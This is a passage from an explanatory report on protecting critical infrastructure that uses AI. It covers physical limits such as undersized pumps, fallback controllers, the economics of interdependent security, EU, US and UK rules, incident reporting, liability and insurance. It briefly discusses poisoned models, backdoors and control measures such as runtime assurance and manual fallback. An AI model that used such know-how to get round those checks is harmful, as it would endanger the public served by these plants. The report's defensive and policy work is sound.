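Idaho National Laboratory, which studied the attack on the Saudi refinery, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which works backwards from the damage. An operator first identifies the few events it could least withstand, then traces the equipment, data and people that each one depends on. Next, it works out how an attacker could use them to cause the event. Finally, it changes the plant so that the attack would fail or do much less harm.

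Suppose a waterworks lets an AI system control a pump that adds a treatment chemical, and the pump is large enough to deliver ten times the normal dose. The operator could install a smaller pump that can't deliver a harmful dose even at full speed, instead of trying for years to ensure that no attacker ever corrupts the AI. Whatever dose the AI then set, it couldn't poison anyone, though it could still add too little.

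The smaller pump leaves less spare capacity, which might matter when the incoming water is unusually dirty. Replacing equipment in an old plant can also be expensive, so the method makes most sense for preventing a handful of catastrophic events. The strongest evidence that equipment size can limit harm is the Norwegian dam, where the valve the attackers controlled was too small to cause a flood. That limit didn't depend on anyone detecting the attack or understanding the software.

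### Measures still to be tested in working plants

Some of these measures have worked in real infrastructure, although not against attacks on AI. Manual operation restored power in Ukraine, an independent safety system shut down the Saudi refinery, and a physical limit protected the river in Norway. Each would work in much the same way if the fault began in an AI component.

The evidence for the newer measures is less direct. Damare and colleagues tested runtime assurance on a detailed power-system simulator, and Malik's shield ran on simulated grids. Bunzel's figures on adversarial training come from image classifiers, and the tests of permission rules for agents used a benchmark. Thapa and colleagues conclude that many safeguards for infrastructure, including runtime assurance, model auditing and tracking where models come from, are still prototypes or adaptations of ordinary IT tools.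 They also note that operators often can't use defences that need full access to a supplier's model, frequent retraining or intrusive tests.

A utility could gather some of the missing evidence without handing control to an unproven system. For example, it could connect the switch and backup controller to live sensor data but not to any equipment, and record when the switch would have transferred control and what the backup would have done. After a year, the utility would know how many false alarms to expect and whether the backup's proposed actions made sense to the staff. It would still not know how the system performs against a determined attacker. Testing that would require a deliberate attack on a realistic copy of the plant.

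## Policy measures and the disputes over them

Operators may protect their AI less than would be best for everyone. A utility that spent a year testing a backup controller, for example, would pay for the whole trial but share the benefit with its customers and neighbours. Much of the harm from an attack can fall on people who have no say in the operator's security budget, as happened in the attack on Change Healthcare. One operator's weakness can also expose its neighbours, which makes their spending on security less worthwhile.

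### Why operators wait for each other

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modeled this problem with two airlines that transfer bags to each other. An airline that screens all the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that the other airline didn't screen.

The same reasoning applies to two utilities with linked networks. Suppose, adapting the paper's invented figures, that an unprotected utility has a 20% chance each year of a direct attack that costs it $1 million. It also exposes its neighbour to a 10% chance of an attack through the link, which would cost the neighbour $1 million. Protection costs $185,000 a year and stops all direct attacks, but not those that arrive through an unprotected neighbour. A second attack in the same year does no further harm. Each utility's expected yearly cost then depends on what both of them do:

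| | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Utility protects itself | $185,000 | $285,000 |
| Utility doesn't | $200,000 | $280,000 |

Protecting itself saves a utility $15,000 if its neighbour is also protected, but leaves it $5,000 worse off if its neighbour isn't. The situation is therefore stable both when the two utilities protect themselves and when neither does. They can remain unprotected even though each would save $95,000 a year if both had protection.

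If p is the chance of a direct attack, q the chance of one through the neighbour, L the loss and c the cost of protection, both outcomes are stable when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL.

With these figures, that means a cost between $180,000 and $200,000. If protection cost $220,000, neither utility would buy it whatever the other did, although both would be better off if each paid that amount than if each faced an expected loss of $280,000.

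The problem gets worse as more computers share a network. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a virus can spread to every machine. If n operators share a network and none of the others is protected, the most that protection is worth to one of them is

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

This comes to $180,000 for two operators, about $77,000 for ten and about $1,100 for 50.

If the government fined unprotected utilities slightly more than $5,000 a year, both utilities in the example would protect themselves and neither would pay the fine. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but somebody would have to pay for it. The government might need to subsidise only one utility, because the other would then have its own reason to protect itself. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could also solve the problem by letting its members refuse business from companies that don't meet its security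 standard. Utilities could similarly refuse to exchange data with a neighbour that left its systems unprotected.

The model assumes that protection stops every direct attack and that the chance of an attack does not depend on what the utilities do. A real gang might attack a protected utility's neighbour instead. That would give each utility a stronger reason to protect itself than the model implies, but some of the money spent on security would only move attacks elsewhere.

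### Laws and standards in late 2026

Governments have mostly dealt with AI in infrastructure by combining general cybersecurity rules with newer rules or guidance on AI. The main instruments differ in whether anyone has to follow them:

| Instrument | Force | Who must act, or is asked to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Mainly developers of AI safety components, with some duties on operators |
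| EU NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Binding through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large operators |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers |
| US Homeland Security framework for AI | Voluntary | Cloud companies, AI developers, operators, civil society and government |
| NIST profile and overlays for AI security | Voluntary for private companies | Organisations that build or use AI |
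| US electricity reliability standards | Binding | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Binding once passed and in force | Operators, data centres and critical suppliers |
| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Developers and users of AI systems |

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

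Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Developers can provide robustness partly through backups and fail-safe plans, so the act doesn't require a model that can't be fooled.

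These requirements were due to apply to infrastructure on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy burden of compliance to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to check compliance. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies that provide or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they have to support that understanding.

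The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that their developers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance don't count. A model that monitors water pressure to detect dangerous bursts would probably qualify. The hypothetical scheduling AI whose ten-day outage cost a utility $20 million probably wouldn't, because its purpose is to run generators efficiently. The act's original preamble also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, such as an AI intrusion detector.

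The EU AI Act classifies an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk based on the use its developer intended, even though the harm from an attack depends on how much the operator relies on the system. An operator could therefore let its manual fallback decay without changing the system's legal status. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the infrastructure category as a "narrow gateway" in its discussion of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

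NIS2 covers some of what the AI Act leaves out, because it applies to an operator's network and information systems whether or not they contain AI. Operators must manage risks to those systems, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep their services running in a crisis. The most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under NIS2, the utility would still have to protect its scheduler, but the company that built the scheduler might have no matching duty under the AI Act.

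### American rules and a paused framework

DHS's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) was the first US federal effort to tailor AI safety and security guidance to infrastructure. It assigned voluntary responsibilities to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Two months later, the new Trump administration revoked the Biden executive order on AI and dissolved the advisory board that had helped develop the framework. Companies can still follow the framework, but most of the federal programme around it is gone.

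The executive order had also required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure they oversee. GAO reviewed all 17 of the first assessments, submitted by January 2024. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, so no agency could fully match its protective measures to the risks. The agencies had only 90 days, and DHS's instructions left out some of the steps.

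DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully explain how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO recommended a further update, and DHS agreed. The recommendation was still open in the latest follow-up because the government had paused its 2024 national security memorandum on infrastructure for a wider review. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish the update by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted their assessments.

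In December 2025, NIST, the federal standards institute, published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has also been developing overlays, which select security controls from an existing catalogue for particular uses, such as AI agents or predictive models. Both are voluntary for private operators.

The clearest binding rules for an American grid operator are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. They apply to any computer system, whatever software it runs, if its loss or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, and having a backup doesn't exempt it. An AI system that opened circuit breakers would probably fall under these standards, but one that prepared the next day's schedule might not, although an attacker could use it to do expensive damage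 over a month.

Federal cybersecurity rules are weaker for water systems. Those that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, including for cyberattacks. In March 2023 the EPA tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement that October after three states and water-industry groups challenged it in court. Such checks might have found the weaknesses that attackers used against water systems in 2026.

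Some states have added their own duties for users and developers of AI. Under a 2025 Montana law, anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk-management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

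### British rules for suppliers

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It would extend existing rules for essential services to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate individual suppliers as critical. An AI company that many water utilities depended on might therefore come under direct supervision, even if it owned no infrastructure. The bill doesn't bind anyone until Parliament passes it and its provisions come into force.

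The government's AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles cover the whole life of an AI system, from assessing threats before building it to disposing safely of its data and model. A small water company could use the code as a list of questions for a supplier but couldn't force the supplier to answer them.

### Testing whether AI is suitable

Most of these rules apply after someone has decided to use AI. Comiter proposes first weighing a system's benefits against the danger of attack, in an "AI suitability test". The test can lead to full autonomy, no AI at all, or something in between, such as AI that assists staff without replacing them.

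Suppose a waterworks considers two AI systems, each of which would save it $300,000 a year. One forecasts demand and has a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The other controls a treatment chemical and has a 0.1% yearly chance of a successful attack, which could do $500 million of damage, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. The waterworks should use the forecaster but not the controller, because only the forecaster saves more than its expected loss. If the waterworks first installed a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose, and this reduced the possible damage to $5 million, the controller's expected loss would fall to $5,000 a year and the controller would be worth using too.

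The probabilities would be hard to estimate in practice. Comiter suggests judging ease of attack partly by whether an attacker could collect data similar to the model's training data. A military system that identifies an enemy's aircraft by radar is vulnerable because the enemy can collect radar data from its own aircraft. A demand forecaster may be vulnerable too if past demand and weather are public.

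Comiter's example shows why an organisation should repeat the test. He concludes that AI is suitable for filtering extremist posts, partly because an attack would leave a social network no worse off than if it had no filter. That is true when the network first installs the filter, but if it then dismisses its human moderators, a failed filter leaves it worse off than before it installed one. Comiter does want organisations to test systems already in use, and to take some offline if they prove too vulnerable.

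He would also have regulators treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made a good-faith effort to assess the risk, which would give organisations a reason to do the test properly. Compliance would be mandatory for government systems and for private uses where an attack would have severe consequences, and optional for the rest. A company might still write a favourable assessment mainly to protect itself from blame, so regulators would need to check some of the answers.

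### Ranking uses by their consequences

A regulator can't examine every AI system in every sector. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) proposes narrowing the task by starting with the functions that AI supports. Officials would first identify the sectors that depend on AI, then the functions within them that use it, and then the functions whose disruption could seriously damage the economy, public health or national security. After that, they would decide which hardware and software needed special protection.

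The proposal builds on a 2013 executive order, under which the government listed the organisations where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects. MITRE says the list quickly showed officials whom to talk to, but it didn't show them where to apply security measures. For example, a power company might use dozens of AI systems, only two of which could cause a blackout.

MITRE wants the government to define unacceptable consequences before anyone decides whether to use AI for a function. These could be a certain number of deaths, an economic loss of a certain size or the failure of a nationally important service. MITRE concedes that any number is somewhat arbitrary, and recommends using thresholds the government has already set for other purposes. But those thresholds are not public, so an operator might not know how close it was to one.

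This ranking would treat the scheduling AI differently than the EU's high-risk category does. If losing the scheduler could black out a region for days, the scheduler would rank highly even though its developer intended it only to save money. The difficulty is finding out which functions depend on AI. Good figures on adoption didn't exist, so MITRE expected the federal agencies responsible for each sector to know. The assessments GAO reviewed a year later suggest that the agencies lacked much of this knowledge.

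### Reporting incidents

Better incident reports would help with the rankings and with almost every uncertain number in the debate, including how often attackers target AI. NIS2 already requires operators to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notice. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

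A 2022 US law requires infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement does not take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which the agency postponed from October 2025 to May 2026.

These deadlines are easier to apply to a locked computer than to a bad forecast, because a utility whose forecasts drift for a month may not know that it has had an incident. Crichton and colleagues found that operators were unsure what counted as an AI incident, how serious it had to be and where to report it if it wasn't a cyberattack. Participants in their workshop agreed that sharing such information would help, but disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory. Compulsory reporting would give a fuller picture of incidents, but operators might describe their mistakes more frankly if reporting were voluntary.

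In an earlier invented example, each attack on an AI component had a 5% chance of becoming public, so there was a 36% chance of hearing about none of 20 attacks in a year. If reporting rules raised each attack's chance of becoming public to 30%, the chance of hearing about none would fall below 0.1%. A year without reports would then be good evidence that attacks were rare. But the rules could achieve this only if operators kept enough records to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

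### Supervising critical suppliers

A bank can't see from its own contracts how many other banks depend on the same AI model. Under DORA, financial firms in the EU must keep registers of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and submit the registers to regulators. European supervisors can combine them to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

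Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can fine a company that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, but they can't directly force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier, but they might hesitate to do so if hundreds of banks depended on that supplier and had no alternative.

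DORA applies only to finance, so it wouldn't reveal that the same AI model also supported 50 water utilities. It could still serve as a template for other sectors.

### Liability and insurance

Another way to make companies account for harm to others is to hold them liable for it. In the example of the two utilities, Kunreuther and Heal's model implies that a utility liable for attacks passing through it to its neighbour would spend up to $300,000 on protection, compared with at most $200,000 without liability. Both utilities would then protect themselves at the assumed cost of $185,000.

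Liability depends on proving what caused the harm. Kunreuther and Heal point out that it took months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Tracing a blackout to one corrupted forecast could be harder, because an attack on an AI system can look like an ordinary mistake.

New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because an attacker exploited the defect. But the rules protect only individuals, so a utility would have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses.

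Insurers could reward good security with lower premiums, but they face the same problem as the utilities. If the neighbour is unprotected, a utility's protection reduces its insurer's expected payments by only $180,000, and a premium cut of that amount wouldn't cover the $185,000 cost of protection. Kunreuther and Heal explain that a single insurer covering both utilities could require both to protect themselves and reduce each premium by $200,000. Insurance can also make security worse if customers become careless because they know the insurer will pay.

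Insurers also struggle with failures that affect many customers at once. Suppose 50 operators each face a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the chances are independent, an insurer with $40 million available could pay every claim in 99.7% of years. If all 50 losses would instead come from the failure of one shared supplier, the average loss is the same, but the insurer would need $500 million to pay the claims when that supplier fails. It might refuse to cover such an event or charge far more than the average loss.

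Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, including losses from attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Utilities might therefore have the least insurance against the attacks that would harm the public most.

### Paying for security at small utilities

Liability does little to change the behaviour of a utility that has no money to spend. If drills, testing and an inventory of AI components cost $200,000 a year, a utility that serves 200,000 households would spend $1 per household, while one that serves 2,000 would spend $100.

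Crichton and colleagues found that small utilities also struggle to hire people who understand both AI and security. Their equipment is often old or custom-built and produces little data for training or testing a model. They also have little influence over standards, so large companies may help write rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Microsoft, which sells AI and security services, funded the workshop behind these findings, but the lack of money and staff at small utilities also appears in other accounts of attacks on water systems.

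The US infrastructure law of 2021 set aside $250 million over five years for cybersecurity at rural and municipal electric utilities. Money can also go further if utilities share specialists. American electricity companies already have a programme for lending each other cyber specialists in an emergency, and Crichton and colleagues recommend expanding such arrangements. However, these specialists are least available when an attack hits every member of the programme at once.

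Small utilities can also save money by buying AI security as a service. The service could give a town of 3,000 people better protection than it could build itself, but if most towns bought the same one, one failure could affect them all. A government that paid for such services could reduce this risk by splitting its contracts among several suppliers, though it would lose some of the savings.

### Binding rules or guidance

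The history of ordinary cybersecurity is the best evidence for binding rules. After Congress failed to agree on minimum requirements, the US government gave infrastructure operators a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. MITRE concludes that a decade of voluntary adoption did not produce a common minimum of security across sectors. The sectors that made the most progress, such as electricity, tended to have a history of security regulation. The interdependence of operators' security helps explain why, since even a willing operator gains less from protecting itself if it expects its neighbours not to protect themselves.

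The link between regulation and progress doesn't prove that the rules caused the progress, because electricity companies may also have had more money or more reason to fear an attack. Making risk assessments compulsory also doesn't guarantee that they will be useful. None of the 17 compulsory federal AI risk assessments measured the level of risk.

Supporters of guidance argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Crichton and colleagues add that infrastructure regulations are usually written so that a company either complies or doesn't, whereas an AI model gives a particular output only with some probability. No operator could meet a rule that its detector must never miss an intrusion, but merely requiring a detector wouldn't ensure that it works. The EU had to postpone its requirements partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

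But guidance can also be confusing. NIST's separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy overlap, and participants in the workshop said that even well-resourced operators could find the combined recommendations burdensome, with no guidance on which to do first. The AI framework also has no equivalent of the "protect" function in the other two, so operators have to work out which ordinary security measures apply.

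Regulators could avoid part of this dispute by making rules about the plant instead of the model. An inspector can't easily establish that a scheduling AI is secure, but can watch staff run the plant without it and time them. A requirement to restore service by hand within, say, 12 hours would have a clear pass or fail result and would still apply when the operator replaced its AI. American gas pipeline operators already have to rehearse a return to manual operation. A manual-operation rule would do little about integrity attacks that nobody notices, so regulators would also need to require independent checks.

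### Securing AI or limiting its use

The case for limiting AI rests on the view of Comiter and the NCSC's technical director that some of its weaknesses have no fix at present. If they are right, a utility may never make a language model safe enough to control a circuit breaker, however much it spends on security. If the utility gives the model no access to the breaker, it does not have to know how well the model's defences work.

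The opposing argument is that going without AI can also cause harm. A utility that rejects an AI leak detector may lose water it could have saved, and one that rejects AI monitoring may give intruders more time. Crichton and colleagues argue that falling behind in using AI for cyber defence would put small operators at risk, especially if attackers use it too. A ban could also lead staff to use unapproved chatbots, which managers cannot secure or switch off.

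Both sides could accept the middle course Comiter recommends, in which an AI system advises staff while people keep control. But automation bias and loss of skill can make the plant depend on the system even if its formal role stays the same. A limit on the system's authority therefore needs to be paired with a check on how much staff rely on it, such as regular shifts without it.

The choice also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. An operator can reasonably experiment if the plant's physical design rules out serious injury, because mistakes would mostly cost money. But if a single wrong command could kill people, the risk may be too high even for a system with an excellent success rate in tests. MITRE's proposal to define unacceptable consequences in advance would help, because an operator that has already bought an AI system has a reason to decide that its risks are acceptable.

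### Duties on operators or on suppliers

Operators know what an AI system does in their plant, but the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know that a waterworks uses it to interpret alarms. The developer also can't practise manual operation or install a smaller pump for the waterworks. Operators choose how much authority to give the system, too. If the law held only the developer responsible, operators would have less reason to make these choices carefully.

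Suppliers, however, can inspect and repair the model. Suppose that testing a scheduling AI for backdoors costs $500,000 and 50 utilities use it. One test by the supplier would cost $10,000 per utility, while 50 separate tests would cost $25 million in total and might be less thorough, because the utilities can't see the training data. MITRE recommends giving special attention to widely used foundation models, since a flaw in one could disrupt dozens of industries.

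CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate for information about built-in AI and for the ability to switch it off. A national grid company might get both, but a town waterworks that buys two controllers a year has little chance of changing a manufacturer's standard contract. It may get these protections only if the law requires the manufacturer to offer them to every customer.

The strongest objection to putting duties on suppliers is that they may respond by forbidding risky uses in their terms of service. A developer could state that its model is not for use in infrastructure, and a small utility might use it anyway because it is cheap. The EU's high-risk category could face a similar problem because it depends on the developer's intended purpose.

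Rules could assign duties to the supplier and the operator according to what each controls. The supplier would test the model, disclose which other models it builds on, report compromises and provide an off switch. The operator would decide what the model may do, check its outputs and keep the fallback working. The hardest cases would be those where both had failed, such as a poisoned update causing an outage that lasted ten days because the utility had stopped practising its fallback. A court might then hold the supplier responsible for the update and the utility for most of the ten days.
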